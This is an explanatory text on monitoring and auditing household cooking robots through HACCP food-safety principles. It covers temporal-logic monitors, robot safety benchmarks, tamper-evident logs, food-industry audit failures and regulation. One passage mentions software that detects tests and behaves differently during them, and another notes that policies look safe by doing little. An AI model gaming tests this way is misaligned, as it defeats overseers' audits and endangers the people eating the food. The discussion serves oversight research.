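The board rule from the previous section is G(raw → (¬ready W clean)). It means that after raw meat touches the board, no ready-to-eat food may touch it until the robot cleans the board. Software can translate this formula into an automaton with three states. The table shows which state follows each event, assuming that only one event happens at a time.

| Current state | Raw meat touches the board | The robot cleans the board | Ready-to-eat food touches the board |
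|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Dirty | Clean | Clean |
| Dirty | Dirty | Clean | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

If the robot cuts chicken and then lettuce without washing the board in between, the automaton moves from "clean" to "dirty" to "violated", and the monitor reports the violation as soon as the lettuce touches the board. The monitor stores only the current state, however long the run lasts. The robot can also check the automaton's transition table before it acts. If the next action would lead to "violated", it can wash the board first.

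Other rules have no definite moment of failure. The formula G(raw → F clean) requires the robot to clean the board eventually, so a monitor can't report a violation until the run ends. The rule needs a deadline to be useful during the run.

### Monitoring robot movements in SafeManip

*SafeManip*, released in May 2026, applies monitors like this to robot policies, here meaning models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Its ten rule templates cover eight hazard categories, including collisions, unstable grips, spills and cross-contamination. They draw on the US Food Code for hygiene and on a technical manual from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, for other hazards. The researchers turned the templates into 20 working rules. If a template requires something to happen eventually, such as an object settling after the robot lets go, the working rule sets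 a five-second deadline.

In the table above, no event leads out of the "violated" state, so the monitor would record one contaminated salad and miss the next. *SafeManip* avoids this by giving each rule a recovery condition. When the robot meets that condition, the monitor re-arms, returning to its starting state so that it can record another violation. For the board, the recovery condition would be cleaning, which makes the board fit to use again but does not decontaminate the lettuce that already touched it.

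A robot that picks up more objects has more chances to drop one, so the researchers divide the number of violations of a rule by the number of triggers, the times the rule came into force. If a robot lets go of 50 objects and two roll away, its violation rate for that rule is 0.04.

They tested seven policies in two simulators, with 50 attempts at each task.

| | RoboCasa365 (kitchen) | LIBERO (tabletop) |
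|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 40 |
| Policies tested | 5 | 7 |
| Runs that broke at least one rule | 29–42%, depending on the policy | 3–27% |
| Correlation between success rate and violations per trigger | +0.66, not statistically significant | −0.99 |

In the tabletop tasks, policies that succeeded more often also broke fewer rules per trigger. In the kitchen, more successful policies tended to break more rules per trigger, though the correlation was weaker. Five policies are too few to show that more capable robots are less safe, but a high success rate in the kitchen was not evidence of safety.

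A comparison within one model is more informative. Different training raised the task success rate of GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA policy, from 17.8 to 54.7 per cent, but its violations stayed at about 0.05 per trigger (each opportunity for a violation).

Across all tasks, failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones. Plating and serving food was an exception, with about 0.10 violations per trigger in successful runs compared with 0.06 in all runs. Robots broke at least one rule in 12 per cent of runs on the simplest kitchen tasks and 60 per cent on the longest.

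Adding a long list of safety rules to the instructions cut one GR00T policy's success rate from 43.9 to 6.9 per cent, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8 to 65.1 per cent. Written rules helped the language-model planners in earlier sections much more, perhaps because those models had more training in following long instructions.

Most of these results concern hazards other than hygiene. In the GR00T training comparison, for example, collisions and unsafe starts to an action made up 88 per cent of triggers.

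The contamination results need particular caution. Robots broke the contamination rule 1.15 to 1.96 times per trigger, more than in any other category. However, contamination was scripted into the tasks, which can begin with raw food already touching boards and plates. The rule is sound, but RoboCasa365 has no cleaning action, so the predicate for cleaning is always false and robots could not comply by washing. Once a robot has handled raw food, it breaks the rule by touching anything clean for more than a second. The researchers therefore treat this figure as a property of the benchmark rather than a fault in the robots.

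A person reviewed all 81 violations that the monitors had flagged in recordings of human-operated robots, and agreed with every one. The reviewer checked only 19 cases in which the monitors had found no violation. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare in the simulators, but weak evidence that the monitors rarely miss a violation.

### Robots that seem safe because they do little

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 household tasks that a robot can complete either safely or unsafely. In some, the robot must put a lid on a container before carrying it, or close a jar before lifting it. A monitor observes each run but never intervenes, so the run continues after a violation and receives separate scores for success and safety.

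Policies with no training on these tasks broke no rules in 78 to 83 per cent of runs, but they almost never finished a task. In at least half of those safe runs, they didn't touch any of the relevant objects. When they did touch one, they broke a rule in 30 to 54 per cent of runs. Inactivity rarely makes a food factory's records look safe, because a production line that makes nothing is easy to notice.

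Peng and colleagues then trained four policies on 8,000 safe demonstrations. Safe completion rose from near zero to between 7.5 and 29.8 per cent, but the robots still broke a rule in 6 to 21 per cent of their successful runs. In the tasks closest to kitchen hygiene, where the robot must wipe a dirty container before pouring food into it, every policy had a safe completion rate below 2 per cent.

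After training, one policy, SmolVLA, broke rules in 37.3 per cent of all runs, up from 16.8 per cent. Its rate fell among attempts, meaning runs in which it touched something, but it made many more of them. A robot maker needs the rate per attempt to judge how reliable a policy is, but the total number of violations determines how many people get hurt.

### What a real robot has to sense

The monitors in both benchmarks read the positions of objects and the contacts between them directly from the simulator. A real robot has to infer these from cameras, force sensors and microphones. *SafeManip* describes this as the main obstacle to using its rules on hardware, and says that anyone who does so must measure how sensing errors affect the monitor.

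Peng and colleagues ran some of their tasks on a physical Franka robot arm and compared the results with simulation in twelve matched settings, with 30 runs per setting in simulation and 30 on the arm. Success rates in simulation and on the real arm were closely correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were not (r = 0.09). A human operator had to score the physical runs because the automatic monitor works only with simulator data. This difference in scoring may explain part of the mismatch, and so may the fact that the scenes matched only approximately. Whatever the cause, a violation rate from simulation is a poor estimate of how often a real robot will break the rules.

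The cooking limit is the easiest to monitor, since a probe measures the temperature directly. The board rule is much harder. Suppose that a robot recognises contact with raw meat 95 per cent of the time, and that the board, the knife, a gripper and the tongs each touch the meat once during dinner preparation. If the robot's errors are independent, it would recognise all four contacts 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). In about one dinner in five, it would treat at least one contaminated object as clean.

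A monitor can filter out brief sensor errors by waiting for several identical readings. *SafeManip* records contamination only after more than 20 consecutive frames of contact, or about one second. This delay is reasonable for collisions but not for raw chicken, because a brief touch can transfer bacteria. A monitor in a real kitchen should count every touch, even though it will raise more false alarms. Filtering also doesn't help when someone blocks the camera for a minute, so besides "clean" and "contaminated" the monitor needs a third value, "unknown", which the robot should treat as contaminated.

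### Intervening before or after a violation

*RoboSafe* (December 2025) is a safeguard that changes the robot's plan when it detects a problem. A language model generates temporal rules from the user's request. Each rule has a trigger, a response and a step window (the number of steps allowed between them). For example, a rule might require the robot to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. Other rules require an action to come before the trigger, or immediately after it.

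Before each step, a program checks these rules against the actions so far. If it finds a violation, it adds the missing response to the plan, and the robot returns to its original task afterwards. The researchers tested the safeguard on three simulated agents that used GPT-4o. On tasks with temporal risks, the average share of safe plans rose from 10 to 36.67 per cent. On ordinary tasks, the success rate fell from 96 to 89 per cent.

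ThinkSafe, another safeguard in the comparison, judges each action separately. It lowered the share of safe plans on the temporal tasks to 6 per cent and often blocked harmless steps. This result supports the case for rules about sequences, although even with *RoboSafe* nearly two-thirds of the plans were unsafe or incomplete. The researchers also ran *RoboSafe* on a physical arm, but only to stop immediate dangers such as waving a knife.

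Adding the missing action works well if the robot does it in time. An extra wash prevents contamination if the program detects that the board is dirty before the robot cuts the lettuce, but after that it protects only the next food.

### Fixing the process and dealing with the food

Food companies avoid that mistake because their corrective actions have to cover the affected food as well as the process. For example, under *Controlling Time and Temperature During Preparation* (2024), a procedure for kitchens, managers must retrain staff who don't follow the procedure and discard food that has spent more than four hours in the temperature danger zone.

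American law requires both parts too. The seafood rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a corrective action plan to keep harmful products off the market and correct the cause of the deviation. The meat and poultry rule, in eCFR's *Corrective actions*, also requires companies to confirm that the control point is back under control and to prevent the problem from recurring. Under FDA's guidelines, the plan should also name the person responsible, and the company should record what it did.

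Robot safety systems often cover only the process. *Verification of deciding requirements* (Gleirscher and Calinescu) describes a controller for factory robots that work beside people. When someone enters a restricted area, the controller switches the robot to a safer mode, communicates with the person, and resumes the task once the danger has passed. This suits collisions because the danger ends when the person leaves. But a robot that has contaminated a salad could follow the same procedure perfectly and still serve it, because the salad stays contaminated when the task resumes.

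### When trying again is wrong

Robots commonly respond to failure by trying again. A gripper that misses a cup reaches for it again, usually without causing harm. Retrying is also right for undercooked chicken still in the pan, because more heat corrects the problem.

If the robot repeated the steps in the right order, washing the board and then cutting the same contaminated lettuce, it would satisfy every rule about the board, but the salad would be no safer. Codex lists three options for affected food: process it again, divert it to another use, or destroy it. The robot could divert the lettuce to a soup, like the celery in an earlier section. Codex gives food containing staphylococcal toxin as its example of food that may have to be destroyed.

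The robot can also contaminate the replacement salad. If it throws away the contaminated lettuce and immediately picks up a fresh head, its gripper may carry bacteria from the old leaves to the new. It has to discard the old lettuce, then wash the board, knife and grippers before touching the fresh lettuce. Because the order of these steps matters, the robot needs to monitor the corrective action too.

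### Corrective actions for the chicken dinner

A plan for the chicken dinner might include these corrective actions:

| Deviation | Restore control | Deal with the food | Tell the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken in the pan is below 74 °C when the cooking time ends | Keep heating and measure again in the thickest part | Keep it once every piece reaches 74 °C | Dinner will be late |
| Undercooked chicken is already on a plate | Wash the tongs and grippers; use a clean plate | Return the chicken to the pan; discard any salad or bread it touched | Don't eat yet, and why |
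| Dirty tongs touched the cooked chicken | Wash the tongs and grippers | Heat the chicken to 74 °C again; discard any salad or bread it touched | Don't eat yet, and why |
| Lettuce touched the contaminated board | Wash and disinfect the board, knife and grippers | Discard the lettuce and everything mixed with it | Why the salad is gone; whether a new one is coming |
| Leftovers missed a cooling deadline or exceeded the growth limit | Check the refrigerator; use shallower containers next time | Discard them | Which food the robot discarded, and why |
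| The temperature probe failed | Repair or replace the probe | Hold the chicken until someone measures it; discard leftovers with no cooling record | The robot needs help |

A more detailed plan could allow reheating the leftovers in some cases, but discarding them is simpler and doesn't require the robot to identify which bacteria grew.

If the robot discovers the problem after dinner, it should discard the rest of the salad and tell everyone who ate some, including guests, what happened and when, because symptoms may not start for days. It should also save the record in case a doctor asks about it.

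The robot has to keep suspect food away from people until someone decides what to do with it. A factory can lock a pallet in a separate area, but people may eat a bowl of salad left on the counter within ten minutes. The robot should therefore cover the salad, label it and put it out of reach.

Codex expects a person with the necessary knowledge and authority to evaluate monitoring results. Most homes have someone with authority over the food, but that person may know little about bacteria and may want to save an expensive meal. The robot's maker should decide in advance which foods the robot will refuse to serve. The robot can't stop people from eating them, but it can explain the risk and record its warning.

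No plan covers every deviation. When an unforeseen one occurs, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a meat or poultry company to separate and hold the product, check whether it is acceptable, keep anything harmful off the market, and have a trained person reassess the plan. Suppose a cat walks across the clean board just before the robot cuts the lettuce, and the plan doesn't cover pets. The robot should stop using the board, set aside any food on it and ask the household what to do. It should also report the event to the maker, who can add pets to the hazard analysis and update the plan for every robot.

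## Checking and auditing the controls

A monitor can wrongly pass a whole dinner because the thermometer reads too high or the camera has mistaken raw chicken for tofu. HACCP therefore adds verification, in which people check that the controls and the monitoring work. Under Codex Alimentarius, someone other than the person who does the monitoring should do this verification. In a robot, the program that monitors the cutting board should likewise not also verify the board's record.

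Verification includes several activities, and each can miss something.

| Activity | For the chicken dinner | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | Read the temperatures, washes and corrective actions | Entries that were false when someone made them |
| Calibration | Test the probe in ice water and boiling water | An accurate probe in the wrong part of the meat |
| Direct observation | Watch the robot switch from chicken to lettuce | What it does on other nights |
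| Sampling | Swab the board or test the salad | Rare contamination |
| Reanalysis | Ask whether the hazards, limits and checks still suit the process | Hazards nobody on the team knows about |

The first four are routine. Reanalysis is a full review of the plan, which a company repeats periodically and whenever something important changes.

Formal verification can't replace these checks. It could prove that a planner never lets lettuce touch a board that hasn't been washed since it held raw meat, but it couldn't prove that washing removes the bacteria. Validation has to establish that. If boards stay contaminated after a wash, as many did in the Cambodian experiment, a robot could follow the rule every time and still contaminate the salad.

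### One vacuum packer for raw and cooked meat

In September 2005, *E. coli* O157 made more than 150 people in South Wales ill, most of them children at 44 schools. The Food Standards Agency (2009) reports that 31 people went to hospital and a five-year-old boy died. Investigators traced the outbreak to meat from a company run by the butcher William Tudor. SFDA's *Food executive sentenced to jail over E. coli outbreak* describes court evidence that the company had used one vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat. Cooking records could not have revealed contamination from the machine, because it would have happened after cooking.

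Hugh Pennington, who led the public inquiry, concluded that Tudor had falsified important safety records and lied to inspectors. Pennington also criticised the inspectors for missing fundamental flaws in the company's HACCP plan, according to FarmingUK's *Inquiry into E. coli case in Wales where butcher was jailed*.

Direct observation should have caught the fault. An inspector could have watched staff switch the machine from raw meat to cooked, or asked them to demonstrate the cleaning. According to barfblog's *E. coli butcher failed to follow food safety rules*, one officer instead accepted at "face value" the manager's explanation of how staff would clean it. Another officer admitted not checking Tudor's claim that the staff had hygiene certificates. Tudor had admitted they were never trained, according to barfblog's *E.coli butcher*.

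Pennington had made recommendations after an outbreak killed 17 people in Wishaw, Scotland, in the 1990s, and was disappointed that they had not prevented the South Wales outbreak. The Food Standards Agency's *Food and feed law enforcement in Wales* (2019) found that councils had since built the South Wales inquiry's recommendations into their procedures.

### False certificates at a peanut company

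Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) supplied ingredients to other food companies. McKenna (2015), in *Peanut Poison Case Warns Food Companies to Take Salmonella Seriously*, reports that PCA's 2008–09 *Salmonella* outbreak left at least 714 people ill and nine dead.

PCA chose and paid its own auditor, from a firm called AIB. In December 2008 the auditor told the manager of the Georgia plant about a coming inspection, adding that "we need to get your plant set up for any audit". The plant received a "superior" rating. *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (2009) contrasts this with audits by Nestlé, a possible customer. In 2002 Nestlé's own auditors found that the same plant had no plan for hazards such as *Salmonella*. They found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé rejected PCA as a supplier.

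Auditors could also report a serious gap without anyone acting on it. Representative Henry Waxman said at a hearing that an earlier outside audit had found no critical control points at the Georgia plant, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Supermarket News reports that a second auditing firm found 21 areas of noncompliance there in April 2008 and still gave the plant a score of 91.

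Reviewing the laboratory results should have exposed the problem. PCA had found *Salmonella* 12 times since 2007, then retested the product until it got a negative result and shipped it, according to the FDA's account in Quality Assurance Magazine's *Congress*. But a negative retest doesn't invalidate a positive result. If 5 per cent of samples from a contaminated batch test positive, a single retest will miss the contamination 95 per cent of the time.

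Customers never saw those positives. Healio (2015) reports that PCA's managers fabricated certificates stating that products were free of pathogens, some for products that nobody had tested. The law at the time did not require a company to tell the FDA about a positive test. A reviewer needed the results directly from the laboratory, along with a list of every test PCA had ordered.

Companies can also forge evidence of inspection. In September 2026, a North Carolina company recalled 167,639 pounds of meat that it had produced without federal inspection and labelled with a fake USDA mark, according to Food Safety News' *More than 83 tons of meat recalled because of fake inspections* (2026).

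### A score of 96 per cent without a disinfectant wash

On 25 July 2011, an auditor spent about four hours at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, and gave it a score of 96 per cent, another "superior" rating. Within weeks, people who had eaten its cantaloupes began falling ill with *Listeria*. By January 2012 the outbreak had infected 146 people and killed 30, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012).

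The auditor had noticed one of the probable causes, writing on the front page of the audit that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution. FDA guidance called for one, but no regulation did, and the auditing firm deducted points only for breaking regulations. The firm's president told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions" and "regulations are law".

The other probable cause was the processing equipment. Both causes were changes the farm had made since its previous audit. In August 2010 the same firm had given the farm a score of 95 per cent, when the farm was still using a hydrocooler, which chilled the melons in chlorinated water. The owners recalled that the auditor called the hydrocooler's recirculating water a potential "hotspot" and suggested replacing the machine. The auditor did not remember whether they had discussed this. The farm bought second-hand potato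 equipment and adapted it for melons. The equipment was hard to clean, and the new process used neither chlorine nor cooling.

Reanalysis should have revealed these faults. A team comparing the new flow diagram with the old one would have seen that a change meant to remove one hazard had removed two controls. The auditor could have made this comparison in 2011 but instead checked the farm against a list, and was not required to swab the equipment. When FDA inspectors took 39 samples that September, 13 contained *Listeria*.

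### Repeated violations at Boar's Head

Inspectors recorded the problems at the Boar's Head plant in Virginia, whose liverwurst caused the deadly 2024 outbreak described earlier. FSIS (2024) counted 35 noncompliance records from 1,048 inspection tasks in six months. On nine dates between February and July, inspectors checking equipment before work began found residue from earlier production.

An early-warning system was supposed to identify risky plants by their rate of violations related to public health. For April to June the plant's rate was 1.47 per cent, below the threshold of 2.49 per cent. FSIS's product samples over the previous six months had also been acceptable.

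The problems went back years. In a 2022 assessment, inspectors found residue on equipment that the plant had already checked and released for use. Marler, a food safety lawyer, writes in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?* that the assessment concluded "No follow up visit is necessary". Beach (2026), in *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak*, reports repeated findings of standing and dripping water in records dating back to at least 2019.

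Inspectors required the plant to correct each violation, but the same kinds of violation kept recurring. Reviewing the records together should have revealed this pattern. FSIS has since told inspectors to consider whether repeated violations are signs of a wider failure. It also introduced weekly checks of *Listeria* risks at plants that make ready-to-eat food, and in-person follow-up visits when an assessment finds systemic problems.

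Other plants had the same weakness. USDA's inspector general had examined 44,128 noncompliance records from pig slaughter plants over three years ending in 2011. Food Safety News' *Too Many Repeat Violators in Hog Slaughter, IG Report Says* quotes the conclusion that enforcement policies "do not deter" plants from repeating violations.

Robots would make the problem with rates worse. A robot that mops and folds laundry all day adds thousands of harmless actions to its record, so its overall violation rate falls even if it contaminates a salad every week. An auditor should count repeats of each violation separately, for each robot and across all robots of the same model.

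### Do audit scores predict outbreaks?

These four cases can't show how well audits work in general, because investigators look hardest at audits that came before a disaster. Studies of inspections compare restaurants with and without outbreaks, and their results conflict.

*Results of Routine Restaurant Inspections Can Predict Outbreaks of Foodborne Illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) compared 28 Seattle-area restaurants that had outbreaks with 56 that didn't. The restaurants with outbreaks had averaged 83.8 out of 100 at a routine inspection, and the others 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak, and those with temperature violations were ten times as likely. But *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) analysed more than 167,000 inspections in Tennessee and found no difference in average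 scores between restaurants with and without outbreaks.

The Seattle study's result for temperature suggests that an auditor learns more from specific violations than from the total score, though the study was small and inspectors in different places score differently. If an audit gives four points to each of 25 controls, a robot that never washes its board after cutting chicken can still score 96 per cent. A robot that fails any critical control point should therefore fail the audit.

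A score is also of little use when almost everyone passes. Primus Labs, the company responsible for the Jensen audits, passed 98.7 per cent of the facilities it audited in 2010.

The best evidence on false reporting comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the trial group, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, while other staff remeasured some emissions. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Food auditors might respond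 differently, but the Peanut Corporation of America also chose and paid the auditor who rated it "superior".

### What the robot should log

An audit of a household robot depends on its log, which has to hold evidence that someone else can reinterpret.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every contact between grippers, tools, surfaces and food, with its time | Rebuild the contact history |
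| Water temperature, detergent, scrubbing force and duration of each wash | Compare the wash with the one the maker validated |
| Temperature readings and where the probe was | Recheck the cooking and cooling limits |
| Periods when a sensor was blocked, switched off or uncertain | Find contacts the robot may have missed |
| Actions by remote operators, and by household members where the robot noticed them | Separate the robot's mistakes from other people's |
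| Versions of the software, safety rules and gripper parts | Link a new fault to a change |
| Deviations, corrective actions and failed calibrations | Find repeated problems and food that was never dealt with |

The maker also has to prevent tampering with the records. One method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later deletes the record of a failed wash, the codes after it no longer match. The robot would send its latest code to an outside organisation each day, so nobody could secretly recalculate the whole chain.

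An entry's code protects it only after the robot has written it. If the software records a wash that never happened, the false entry will still have a valid code. An auditor can catch some false entries by checking them against independent sensors. For example, a logged 30-second wash at 18:40 is suspicious if the microphone recorded no running water then.

### Replaying the contact history

An independent program then replays the log from the beginning and computes what was contaminated at each step. Suppose the robot's software tracks boards, tools, grippers and food, but its designers overlooked the tap.

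| Time | Event | The robot's own conclusion | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:02 | Left gripper holds raw chicken | Gripper contaminated | Gripper contaminated |
| 18:05 | Gripper turns on the tap | Gripper contaminated | Gripper and tap handle contaminated |
| 18:06 | Robot washes the gripper | Gripper clean | Gripper clean, handle contaminated |
| 18:07 | Gripper turns off the tap | Gripper clean | Gripper contaminated again |
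| 18:10 | Gripper picks up lettuce | No violation | Lettuce contaminated |

The replay finds the error only because whoever wrote it included tap handles. Unlike the checker in *HygieneRoboBench*, an auditor's checker should therefore not share its hygiene rules with the planner. A different team should write the checker, with a microbiologist who did not work on the robot.

Replaying a log takes little computation, so the checker can check every dinner. A person can then review the violations, a random sample of dinners without any, and any dinner where the robot's and the checker's results differ.

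### Calibration and unannounced trials

A replay can't recover a contact that the robot never detected. To measure how often the robot misses contacts, an auditor could stage 200 contacts with raw meat in a test kitchen, under varied lighting and with some partly hidden. If the robot records 190, it missed 5 per cent, and the true miss rate under those conditions is probably between 2 and 9 per cent.

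The temperature probe is easier to calibrate. Ice water is at 0 °C, and water boils at 100 °C at sea level, so the robot can check its probe whenever it cooks pasta. As with monitoring, frequent checks limit how much food becomes suspect when the probe fails one.

The auditor also needs to watch the robot work without letting the maker prepare it. One way is to buy a robot from a shop and install it in an ordinary-looking kitchen. This matters because software can be written to detect a test and change how a product behaves during it. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had used such software in its diesel cars, which ran their pollution controls fully only during official emissions tests.

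In each trial, the auditor could put harmless tracer bacteria on the chicken and swab the finished salad. This tests the sensors, the planner and the hygiene rules together, and doesn't rely on the robot's log. But even if thirty salads are clean, the contamination rate could be almost 10 per cent, by the sampling formula in the first section. The auditor should therefore concentrate the trials on difficult evenings, when the dishwasher is full, the tongs are missing or someone borrows the knife.

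An audit has to count every trial. If a robot contaminates the salad half the time, and its maker may run three trials and report only the best, the robot passes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. PCA's retests raised the company's chance of passing in the same way.

### After a software update

An audit of Jensen Farms looked clean, and a year later auditors should have found that the process had changed. A robot's process can change overnight in thousands of homes at once.

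The maker should first compare the old and new versions. It can run both in simulation from the same several thousand starting points, taken from test kitchens and past deviations, and let the independent checker replay the results. Replaying old logs alone isn't enough, because the new planner may choose actions that aren't in them. The maker should look for missing controls as well as new violations. For example, an update might make the robot clear the table faster by leaving out a gripper wash.

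People should carry out a full reanalysis when an update changes planning, perception, cleaning or the gripper. Doing this after every minor update would be impractical, so a new voice or a corrected spelling mistake needs only a log entry. The maker could then release the update to a small number of homes first and compare violations there with those in homes still using the old version.

Whoever audits the update should not have helped design it. An FDA official who had experience as an outside auditor told the committee's staff that an auditor who gives a client the kind of advice Jensen Farms described has an inherent conflict of interest.

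### What privacy in the home rules out

Food inspectors can enter a factory without warning, photograph it and publish what they find. Most households would not accept this, so unannounced trials have to take place in test kitchens or in the homes of volunteers who have agreed to surprise visits.

Privacy also rules out sending continuous video to the maker or an auditor. Even a log without images is sensitive, because someone could use a year of recorded contacts and meals to learn when the home is empty, what medicines people take and whether a guest stayed overnight.

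Much of the checking can happen on the robot. The independent program would replay the log there and send out only the software version, the number of times each rule applied and the number of violations. After an illness, the household could choose to release the detailed record of one evening. The robot would have to keep these detailed records for about three months, since *Listeria* infections can take up to ten weeks to cause symptoms.

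Without images, an auditor can't tell whether the robot mistook chicken for tofu in a particular home. Its camera tests have to include enough different kitchens to make up for this, but the auditor will still miss some errors that occur only in unusual homes.

### What robot safety rules require

Robot safety standards originated in factories, where the main danger was a moving arm. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) finds that the standards for industrial and collaborative robots, ISO 10218 and ISO 15066, largely focus on collisions.

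ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, applies more closely to the robots discussed here. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which is broad enough to include a wet stair or an open gate, unlike the Codex definition. Under the standard, makers should also consider incorrect decisions by the robot, which could include cutting lettuce on a dirty board. But it has no specific rules on contact history and does not require a log that an outsider could replay. ISO has been working on a revision that extends the standard to service robots in general.

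UL 3300, an American and Canadian standard for service, education and entertainment robots, deals mainly with dangers such as fire, electric shock and moving parts. To get certification, a maker submits its robot to an outside laboratory. UL also makes unannounced factory visits to check that the maker is still building the product the laboratory approved, but these visits don't check how the robot behaves in a kitchen.

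The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applying from January 2027, requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Some autonomous machines whose behaviour evolves must also record data on their safety software's decisions and keep it for a year. Authorities can request both records, but only to check that the machine complies with the regulation. Machinery that handles food must have surfaces that people can clean before each use, but the regulation does not specify the order in which a machine may touch raw and ready-to-eat food.

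The regulation requires outside assessment for certain safety systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer might argue that this doesn't cover a model that stops learning before sale, or that hygiene is not one of the robot's safety functions. The regulation also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but defines this as a change the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned. A planned update that removes a gripper-washing step could therefore avoid reassessment.

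The regulation may not cover household robots at all. It excludes domestic appliances already subject to EU laws on electrical safety or radio equipment, and it is unclear whether a humanoid that cooks and cleans is a domestic appliance. A robot built for restaurants would be less likely to be excluded.

### Who would inspect the robot

A restaurant health inspector already has authority over the food, whether a person or a robot prepares it. The inspector could ask for the robot's log and watch the robot switch from raw chicken to salad, but few inspectors are trained to read such logs.

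Nobody has the job of auditing food safety controls in a home. The EU's food hygiene law exempts private domestic cooking, and American health departments inspect businesses. Product safety agencies can order recalls, and American companies must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but both usually happen after a defect has become apparent. A few contaminated salads in different homes might never be traced to a robot.

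The nearest substitute is a testing laboratory that the robot maker hires, but this would create the same conflict of interest as at PCA and Jensen Farms, which hired their own auditors. A regulator could avoid this by copying the trial in Gujarat. Robot makers would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would choose the laboratory, have a second one repeat some of its tests, and publish every result.

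## Whether HACCP has made food safer

Laboratory tests have shown for many foods that HACCP's limits, such as those for milk and cooling, kill bacteria or stop them growing. Showing that businesses follow the procedure, or that fewer people fall ill because of it, requires evidence from working businesses and from patients, and that evidence is much weaker. People who call HACCP "tested" may be making any of these three claims.

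### *Salmonella* on American meat

The largest body of data comes from the United States, where FSIS's 1996 rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, required every federally inspected meat and poultry plant to use HACCP. Large plants had to comply from January 1998, small ones from January 1999 and very small ones from January 2000. Inspectors then tested raw products for *Salmonella*. FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003* compares their results with national surveys from before the rule. The table gives the percentage of samples that tested positive.

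| Product | Before the rule | 2000 | 2003 | All tests, 1998–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 20.0 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| Pigs | 8.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 13.8 | 35.5 | 22.5 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 26.4 |

Every product was less contaminated in 2003 than before the rule, but chicken had become more contaminated since 2000.

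FSIS warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. The early surveys gave more weight to plants that produced more meat, whereas the later figures count every sample equally, and inspectors visited different plants each year. Only 4 per cent of the ground beef samples came from large plants, and 4.4 per cent of those were positive. If large plants make most of the country's ground beef, the real rate fell from 7.5 per cent to something closer to 4.4 than to 2.8. For broilers, large plants had the lowest rate, so the later figures understate the fall.

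The tests changed too. WATTAgNet, a poultry industry news site, reports that FSIS switched to screening samples for bacterial DNA in 2003. FSIS then changed how it chose samples in 2006. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* notes that the agency later warned readers not to judge trends from the share of positive tests.

Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, compared more than 650,000 samples from plants, taken between 2000 and 2018, with about 100,000 from shops. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but the size and direction of the change varied between products and over time. They concluded that the data were not enough to identify the cause.

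Smaller studies don't settle whether HACCP has made food safer. *Evaluation of the Microbiological Status of Cattle Carcasses in Mongolia* found about one-seventh as many bacteria on the rump of carcasses in a plant with HACCP as in one without it, but it compared only two plants, so any other difference between them could explain the result. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Interventions* pools studies of single treatments for pig carcasses, so it provides evidence about particular controls rather than HACCP as a whole.

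### The *Salmonella* standards in the same rule

The 1996 rule also set performance standards, which cap the number of *Salmonella*-positive samples allowed in a set. FSIS chose the caps so that a plant running exactly at the permitted level would have an 80% chance of passing. For each size of plant, the standards took effect on the same day as HACCP, so no group of plants had one without the other. The rule also ended a system in which, as the National Law Review (2021) describes it, government inspectors were responsible for approving production decisions.

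A plant might have cleaned up because it identified its hazards, because it feared failing a test, or because its managers could no longer leave decisions to an inspector. FSIS expected standards to prevent illness. *Survey of U.S. broiler establishments on Campylobacter Performance standards for parts* cites a later FSIS forecast that *Campylobacter* illnesses would fall by 32 per cent if half the plants that failed a new standard for chicken parts went on to meet it.

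A 2001 court ruling stopped the government from closing a plant for failing the *Salmonella* standard, which provides a rough way to separate the effect of HACCP from that of the standard. If fear of the standard had been the main reason contamination fell, contamination should have risen after the ruling. Between 2001 and 2003 it rose in large broiler plants, from 9.7 to 12.2 per cent of samples. But in ground beef, which the plant in the court case made, it fell from 2.8 to 1.7 per cent, so neither explanation fits both products.

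### Did fewer people fall ill?

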